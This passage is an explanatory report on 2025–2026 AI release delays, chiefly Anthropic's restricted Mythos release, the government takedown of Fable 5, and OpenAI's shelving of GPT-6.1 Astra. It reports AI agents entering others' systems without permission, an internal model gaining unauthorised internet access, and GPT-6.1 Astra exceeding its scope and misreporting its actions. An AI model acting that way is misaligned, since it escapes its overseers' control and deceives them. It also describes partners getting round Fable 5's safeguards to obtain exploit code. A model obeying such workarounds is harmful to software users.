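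Liang had good commercial reasons not to rush a successor to R1. R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and an ordinary successor would have encouraged people to call R1 a fluke. DeepSeek also had less to lose by waiting than a company that depends on subscriptions, because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its research.

### Telling a safety delay from a quality delay

From outside, a delay to fix a security flaw looks the same as a delay to improve a benchmark score. As with Claude in 2022, the best clue to the reason is the condition the model had to meet before release. Avocado had to compete with Gemini 3, while Muse, according to Shah, had to meet a minimum standard of security.

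| Product | Delay | Reported reason | Source of the reason | Founder's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | From April 2025; never released | Weak results | Unnamed insiders | Unknown |
| R2 | From May 2025 | Weak results; trouble with chips | Unnamed insiders | Reportedly withheld his approval |
| Avocado | From March 2026 | Behind Google's best model | Unnamed insiders | Unknown |
| Muse agent | Several months, to September 2026 | Security | Shah and Zuckerberg | Defended the delay publicly |

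Meta's executives explained the delay of Muse, while the reasons for the other three delays came from anonymous insiders. Companies are more willing to explain a delay that makes them look responsible, so a company with a disappointing model can benefit from attributing its delay to safety. That explanation is harder to make convincing if the company has to publish what it tested and changed, as OpenAI did after postponing its open-weight model.

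Some release delays serve both safety and commercial interests. An agent that exposes its owner's photos is unsafe and a bad product, so fixing it helps both the company and the customer. Zuckerberg's belief that the market will reward alignment depends on most dangers being of this kind. A model that is very good at finding security holes in other people's software is different, because the ability that makes it dangerous also makes it worth buying.

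Delaying a model because of poor quality can incidentally protect people, since an unreleased model can't hurt the public. But such delays hold back weak models. If Behemoth or R2 had performed very well, the reported reason for delaying it would have disappeared, even though there would have been more reason for caution.

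## Claude Mythos, a release limited to partners

In February 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was well ahead of anything it had trained before. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws that Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. On 7 April the company announced that only selected organisations defending important software could use it. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with safeguards that block dangerous work. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

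| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Many of the launch partners as well |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5; trusted partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users |
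| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Carlini's warning

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before allowing wide internal use. It wanted some assurance that Mythos would not damage the company's computer systems.

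Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, first tried Mythos while attending a wedding in Bali. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* says he was staggered by what it could do. A mid-June Wall Street Journal profile, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, describes what he did next. In early March, he told a packed room of security experts in San Francisco that current models were better than he was at finding vulnerabilities. Two days later he wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet." In a memo that month, he argued for a slowdown because Mythos was the first model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities "at scale".

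Carlini was known for debunking claims about AI and security. In 2019, while working at Google, he thought OpenAI was unreasonable to suggest that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release. Anthropic had reason to like this account of a sceptic persuaded by evidence, since it had just sent him to Washington to reassure officials. But the Journal quotes what he wrote in March, before Anthropic had announced anything or needed to defend itself. No comparable document about the first Claude has surfaced.

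Nobody has said whether the note changed anyone's mind. By 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic must have decided on some form of limited access soon after Carlini wrote, or possibly before. The public heard about Mythos earlier than Anthropic intended because a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about a coming wave of models that would find and exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

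### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, the company had assessed whether the model could help people make known or new chemical and biological weapons, whether it might sabotage Anthropic's work, and whether it could automate research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and that for new weapons it would stay low even after a general release. It covered hacking, the ability that led it to withhold the model, in a separate chapter.

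The restriction was therefore discretionary. This reflects well on Anthropic's leaders, who gave up sales that their own rules allowed. But it also reveals a gap in those rules, which would not have stopped Amodei from selling Mythos to everyone in April.

When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy does require it to publish an explanation of how the new model changes the risks. Anthropic published this explanation for Mythos Preview on 7 April, weeks after the first outside partners had started using the model.

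Amodei's part in the decision is less well documented than Carlini's. The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on the risk analysis, but the policy did not require the restriction, so it doesn't show who decided on it. Anthropic wrote "we" in the system card, and Amodei used the same word when he defended the decision in October. He must have approved it, given how much money and attention were at stake. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, an opinion column from May, describes him as eager for Mythos to reach the public, so he probably regarded the restriction as temporary from the start.

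### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

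The terms limited partners to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity. They could look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, and simulate attacks to test their own systems. The terms excluded ordinary programming and office work, although Anthropic rated the model far above its others at those tasks too. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

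Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million buys about 800 billion output tokens, far more than a demonstration would need.

Anthropic did not set a date for wider release. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the main model from answering when a request looks harmful.

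If Anthropic sets a classifier to block only clearly dangerous requests, some attackers will get through by disguising what they want. Also blocking requests that are probably innocent makes disguised attacks more likely to fail, but it stops more honest programmers too. For Fable 5, the company chose a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model and accepted that customers would find the refusals frustrating. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of people working on the problem.

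Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same new model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 permits it for trusted partners. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company felt comfortable releasing Fable 5 because it was "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

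The timing fits reasonably well with the conditions Anthropic announced in April. The company said it would wait for safeguards, put more people to work on them and launch when it thought they were good enough. But Anthropic alone decided what counted as good enough, and it had not published a test score that the classifiers had to reach.

This exception then became Anthropic's normal way of releasing its strongest models. In September Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same two forms, and in October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

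### Amodei's account of the cost

Amodei defended the restriction on 21 October 2026, in a long reply on X to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic had shared a draft AI safety bill with Congress, the draft had leaked, and critics objected that it would override much state law. Two days before Amodei's reply, Calvin had written that the company's response still did not engage with the heart of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

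Calvin also listed nine things about Anthropic that troubled him, which thezvi reproduces. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the heavy use of Claude to speed up AI research, and the weaker pause commitment in February's Responsible Scaling Policy. The list did not include Mythos, which Amodei himself cited as one of nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

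He wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone, and that Anthropic had likely sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". As a result, he said, many companies had secured their systems before models with such abilities became widely available. He acknowledged that Anthropic could have run the programme better. The phrase "I take responsibility", which gives Constantin's article its title, refers to mistakes on Calvin's list, not Mythos.

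Amodei counted the delay from February, when staff first used the model, to June, a span of fifteen weeks. The first six of those weeks passed before the April announcement. Staff had received an early version, so Anthropic would have needed some of those six weeks to finish, test and prepare the model even for an ordinary launch. The restriction itself probably delayed a general release by between nine weeks and three months.

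He also left out that Anthropic kept using the model itself. In a risk assessment published with the April announcement, Anthropic wrote that its staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for programming and for generating data. Because the restriction kept the model from customers and rivals but not from Anthropic's own researchers, it cost the company sales without slowing its research. A later delay did slow that research. In November, Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. The restriction did not seem to bother investors, who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, when the public still had no access to the model.

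Amodei didn't mention that the company's policy had left him free to launch. Saying so would have helped his case by showing that Anthropic accepted the cost voluntarily. But it would also have supported Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's restraint now depended on what its leaders chose at the time.

Even so, the decision is better evidence of Amodei's priorities than the delay of the first Claude, because by 2026 Anthropic could estimate fairly well how much it would earn from the best model on the market. The earlier delay also proved less exceptional than he had suggested. NDTV reported his remark about a "one-time overhang" in the same month that his staff began using a model the public would not see for more than three months.

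### Publicity, capacity and customers

Many people doubted that safety was the real reason. In TechCrunch's *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet*, published the week of the announcement, a reporter wondered whether the security concern was a cover for a bigger problem at the company. Critics have suggested that Anthropic wanted publicity, lacked the computers to serve the model, or wanted to reward large customers with exclusive access.

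Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded to the alarm about Mythos by writing that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who see such warnings as marketing, given that Anthropic released Fable to the public only two months later. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and the Mint column argued that the model's power would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration.

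But the quick release of Fable is weak evidence of a stunt. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. Carlini's note is stronger evidence against the theory, because he was writing to colleagues and had nothing to sell them. People outside Anthropic could also check some of the claims. Mythos Preview had found flaws, one of them 27 years old, in OpenBSD, a notably secure operating system, in the Linux kernel and in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic reported the flaws, and the maintainers had fixed them by 7 April.

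Experts could accept all this and still disagree about how alarming it was. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity specialists were divided over whether the model was a major break from the past or an expected step in a direction that already worried them. Anthropic plausibly gained publicity from the decision, and its managers can hardly have overlooked that benefit, but they did not need to invent a danger to get it.

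A shortage of computing power is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, Claude had 42 major outages in 90 days around March and April, and Anthropic quietly reduced the effort its models put into answers to save computing power. The post argued that Anthropic could not keep its existing product running and was withholding a new one for lack of capacity, while claiming to do so out of caution. The blog is hostile to Anthropic, and nobody has confirmed its figures. Still, Mythos was plainly expensive, as the title of The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* suggests. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy extra credits. These limits suggest that the model was costly to serve.

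The terms of Project Glasswing are the best evidence against the explanation that Anthropic limited the release because it was short of computing capacity. A company with too little capacity can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve, without restricting what customers use the model for. Anthropic instead gave away up to $100 million of usage and forbade its partners to use the model for anything except security. Scarce capacity could explain why it chose 50 organisations in April rather than 500, but not why it restricted what they could do with the model. Capacity may also have made the decision easier, because Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone in April even if it had wanted to, although Amodei assumes that it could have in his phrase about economic rationality.

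The partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were customers and also sold Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so their goodwill was useful to Anthropic. Early access to the best model might persuade a bank or a chip maker to sign a larger contract later, and partners who had built Mythos into their security work would probably pay to keep using it once the free usage ended.

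Yet a company that mainly wanted to reward its customers would have let them use the model for whatever they liked. It would not have helped Google and Microsoft, which build competing AI, or unpaid maintainers of open-source software, who have little money to spend. Large firms run most of the software that everyone depends on, so the partner list would look much the same whether Anthropic was trying to please them or protect the internet. The limits on use are therefore better evidence of motive than the list, and they favour Anthropic's account.

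Withholding a model can also protect its maker by preventing rivals from training their own models on its answers. In his October post, Amodei wrote that such copying was generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, though a competitor might doubt that. Fortune reported a related complaint about Fable 5, which silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. The detail appeared in a 319-page safety document, and after a backlash from researchers, Anthropic promised to be more open about it. Although the complaint concerned the June release rather than the April restriction, it gave people a fair reason to ask whom a safeguard was protecting.

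Anthropic probably withheld Mythos mainly because of its hacking ability. No other explanation accounts for both Carlini's note and the limits on use. The publicity and the goodwill of large customers offset some of what Anthropic gave up, and any shortage of computers would have left it with fewer sales to lose.

### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The figure does not measure how many were fixed, and finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainers have written a correction and users have installed it. According to the Journal's profile, companies were worried about how to test and install the huge number of corrections before hackers could exploit the flaws.

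Access was also very uneven. An organisation that joined in April had nine weeks with the model before the public launch, while the roughly 150 that Anthropic added on 2 June had one week. Much of the economy runs on obscure programs that no partner was responsible for, and many of these had never faced such testing. Anthropic could have got more out of the delay by adding those 150 organisations in April or May. It said that new members had to meet security requirements. Checking these takes time, and every additional user increased the chance that the model would reach someone who would misuse it.

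Defenders still had a head start after 9 June, because Fable 5 blocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, while partners could use Mythos 5 without those blocks. It would end when attackers could get a comparable model, from any company, without such safeguards.

That took longer than four months. At the end of June, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI rated one of its own models Critical for cybersecurity, though its thresholds differ from Anthropic's and the two ratings are hard to compare. In October, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had an interest in stressing this, because a close Chinese rival strengthens its case for regulation and for limits on exports to China. If Anthropic was right, the defenders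 had about six months from the April announcement, and its lead in this field lasted about seven months from February.

These dates make Amodei's estimate of his loss believable. If Anthropic was ahead for seven months and kept the model from the public for three and a half of them, it gave up about half its lead, at least in hacking. But most customers would have bought Mythos for programming and office work, where rivals may have caught up sooner.

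It is impossible to say whether the delay prevented any attacks. If a partner fixed a flaw in May, nobody can tell whether attackers would otherwise have exploited it, and nobody knows how many attackers would have used Mythos if Anthropic had sold it in April with weaker safeguards. The case for a benefit is still much stronger than it was in 2022, because this time the company told defenders what was coming and gave them the model to prepare with.

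### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Days after Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way round some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

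On Friday 12 June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told Amodei and other Anthropic leaders to take the new models down that day or face a ban on foreign users. A source close to the company told the Journal that officials allowed the company 90 minutes and gave no details of the security risk. Amodei did not agree to take the models down. President Trump approved the ban, and shortly after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Amodei a letter announcing export controls on both models.

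The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Formally, cutting off Americans was Anthropic's decision, because the order banned only foreign users. But officials had already asked for a full withdrawal, and the order they wrote left the company little choice.

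Anthropic maintained that the danger was slight. It found that several weaker models, including rivals' models that were already public, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the single piece of attack code. Independent researchers who studied Amazon's report concluded that Amazon had not got the model to write the code for an attack with its safeguards entirely removed, which was what officials feared most. If they were right, the order kept Fable 5 from the public over something people could already do with other products. But the officials had to decide within hours, based on a warning from the head of a company that knew the model well.

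Personality clashes were also to blame, according to an Axios report relayed by Willison (2026) and based largely on unnamed people close to each side. Some officials were frustrated that they could not reach Amodei at once, while the source close to Anthropic said he was on the phone within an hour. Anthropic and the government were already in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models as it wished.

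Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington with other technical staff to argue for Fable's return. Three months earlier he had urged the company to hold Mythos back. His position was consistent, since Fable had safeguards that Mythos had lacked in March, but he was now asking officials to accept that no safeguard is perfect. The company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more of programmers' harmless requests. For two weeks the order had also kept defenders from using Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had made for them. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day.

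Amodei had opposed this use of government power. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that he resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Yet in an essay published the same month, he had argued that the government should be able to block the release of AI models. Anthropic objected to the procedure and called for a durable, transparent one, with rules that applied equally to every developer.

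Before 12 June, Anthropic's leaders alone decided who could use Mythos, when, and on what terms. To settle the dispute, the company promised to give officials early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with government testers before each broad release. Amodei could still choose a launch date, but he now knew the government could reverse his choice in an afternoon.

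## Models held back after the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Executives deciding whether to release a model had mostly worried about what users might do with it, and now they also had to consider what it might do on its own. That autumn, OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to launch, Google limited early access to one, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one. All three companies also launched strong new models in the same months.

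### A Critical model goes on sale

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes two ways to reach that level. A model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rules call for further development of a model at that level to stop until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

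OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, starting with selected organisations. Safeguards for such a model take more than two days to build, so the company must have started on them in August or earlier. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that a day after the release began, OpenAI was already extending access to business customers and to Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month.

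OpenAI's lasting restriction was on what Astra would do for users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserves the strongest cyber functions for a small group. Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in a similar way in June.

*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models and came meaningfully close to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026).

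### The model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to Astra. The new model could handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

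Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work. According to the Journal's report, the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

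Each of these faults makes the other more dangerous. A user can find out that an agent has exceeded its instructions and stop it if the agent reports honestly, but if it misreports what it did, the user may learn of the problem only from the victim. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had particular reason to fear that combination in a product it was about to add to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

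The decision partly served OpenAI's customers and reputation, because an agent that misreports its work is also a poor product. But nobody reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was too weak to sell, which was the explanation for the delays of Meta's Behemoth and DeepSeek's R2. The model's persistence was a commercial strength, and Jain described the choice as a trade-off. This is therefore one of the clearer safety delays, though OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself.

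The training pause may have turned the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra into a cancellation. A week earlier, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Developers usually correct bad behaviour with more training, but OpenAI had just said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The first reports differed on whether the company had delayed Astra or dropped it.

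OpenAI turned out to have dropped the limited release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October. No such release has come to light, and the next Astra that customers received was GPT-6.2, on 17 November. OpenAI did release smaller 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which went to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in October. OpenAI said this model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations honestly, which are the qualities that GPT-6.1 Astra had lacked. However, GPT-5.6 Terra is an older model, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra would have met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

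### What followed the shelved launch

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra could be the withheld model with further training, or a different model. Either way, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, depending on the planned launch date in October.

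OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding work at lower cost. Both models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the company responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. It released both models to ordinary paying subscribers and developers, not just to selected users.

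| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra | The company |
| 1 September | Rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | The company |
| 3 September | Starts releasing GPT-6 Astra | Brockman, at a press briefing |
| 28 September | Withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain |
| October | Releases GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical | The company |
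| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both rated Critical | The company |

Within eleven weeks of OpenAI's first Critical rating, such ratings had become common among its products. Terra costs $5 per million output tokens, and OpenAI suggests using it to read invoices. Releasing such models is defensible if the safeguards work, because they filter dangerous requests whoever sends them, and a company can reuse them once it has built them. But Terra keeps the protections built for GPT-6 Astra, so a way around them may work on more than one model.

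None of these accounts attributes a particular decision to Altman. The Associated Press traces the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the outcome. Altman may have accepted their advice or left the matter to them. Sixteen days earlier he had publicly agreed that AI companies needed to slow down, so overruling the researchers would have been awkward. He was also due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference the next day, so even if he only let the decision stand, he gave up an obvious chance to promote a new flagship model.

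### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and at first gave access only to selected users. The restriction probably did not last long. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary, reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Argon was the first of them, the restriction lasted about two weeks, but it could have lasted longer if the four do not include Argon.

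The last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, came first on a ranking of coding agents, according to Google. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI. One critic of Amodei's November essay contrasted Kilpatrick's statement with Amodei's call for the government to stop that process. Google's launches also help show what Anthropic and OpenAI gave up by waiting, because a company that waits loses ground only to rivals that keep releasing models. It is not known whether Pichai or Demis Hassabis decided to restrict Argon's initial release.

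### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes his fear that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet".

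Under his three-step plan, companies would let permanent outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee, agree on safety standards with one another, and support international cooperation. Altman also promised to accept such evaluators, and Musk said he agreed. Neither promise required anyone to postpone a model.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a 154-page report on people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarises how much work these people gave Claude. Some used it to help write malicious software. Others let it run commands on live networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most automated cases, groups of agents pursued several victims at once for hours or days, and one operator ran thirteen data-collecting agents on a schedule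 without supervision. Anthropic chose these cases itself, and nobody has independently verified them. It also noted that a human had directed every step of the operations behind several of the worst break-ins.

The report helps explain why Anthropic later made detecting misuse a condition of release. A company that checks only single answers could miss an operation made up of harmless-looking requests spread over many agents and days.

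Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases were consistent with the essay, in which Amodei asked that safeguards keep up and said explicitly that he was not asking anyone to stop training models. But a company can always claim that its safeguards are keeping up, and for the first eleven weeks after the essay customers could see no sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

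### What Anthropic put off in November

In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced three restrictions on Anthropic's own work. They apply at different stages of a model's life cycle, though news reports often combined them under a headline about a delayed model.

| | Release pause | Training delay | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic puts off | General release of new frontier models | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Using a newly trained frontier model to make later ones more capable |
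| How long | Until it can detect misuse better | At least six weeks, to January | 14 days |
| Main danger | Users who do harm with the model | Theft of the model, or a badly aligned one | AI progress too fast for people to check |
| What goes on meanwhile | Sales of existing models | Smaller-scale work | Research on safety, security and alignment |

Of the three, only the release pause directly keeps a finished model from the public. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company is postponing some launches because the safeguards against misuse are not strong enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models commercially and inside the company.

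It is unclear when the pause began. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay, so it either stopped releases after that or, as seems more likely, did not count an update as a new model. The models on hold may include the three unreleased ones that METR found at Anthropic. Customers can still buy everything that was on sale on 9 November, so in its first weeks the pause cost Anthropic only the extra sales a better model would have brought.

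Anthropic's training delay held back a model before it was trained. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Although he said that no incident had led to the decision, he was conceding that in the autumn his company had not been ready to train the model it had planned to start in November.

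A company has to secure a model early because even partly trained weights are worth stealing, and stolen weights, like published ones, can't be recalled. A company that moves a model to more secure computers only at launch has left it exposed for months. Some decisions that affect alignment also come early, such as the choice of pretraining data.

Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, says that Anthropic reports moving dozens of specialists to security work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. The company also says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems it found in its internal systems, has built isolated computing environments to protect the weights, and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own where it can. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale work would continue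 and recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors. He said he would extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

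His part in these decisions is better documented than Altman's in the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. He announced them under his own name, explained them at length and tied his reputation to them. But he wrote "we", so it isn't clear whether they were his idea.

### The wait before a model helps build its successor

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In his comparison, the chain reaction is each model helping to build a better one, which then does the same work faster.

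If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, a fixed fourteen-day wait lengthens the development cycle by about 8%. If AI ever shortened that cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. The wait therefore has a greater effect as progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice the change in time and decide to slow development.

However, the rule slows only the loop, not the research as a whole, because researchers may keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one. Two weeks is also a short time to study a new model. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, with an expert agency able to extend the period. A wait that long would allow at most about four to six generations a year in a chain where each model helps build the next.

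AI already speeds up Anthropic's work considerably, although people still direct it. METR reported in November that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the gain probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. Well-specified tasks make up only part of research. Amodei wrote that today's AI cannot build its successor alone, but may be able to in the near future, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let it.

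### The statement by Altman and Brockman

Later the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how much more intelligent AI may become than people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

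Their reason for the first principle, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goes further than most safety rules, under which a more capable model is acceptable once it passes its tests. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote on X that the position did not come naturally to him, adding, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." The post is good evidence of what he was willing to say in public that autumn, but it doesn't concern any particular model.

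OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word one chance in ten would have a perplexity of ten. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

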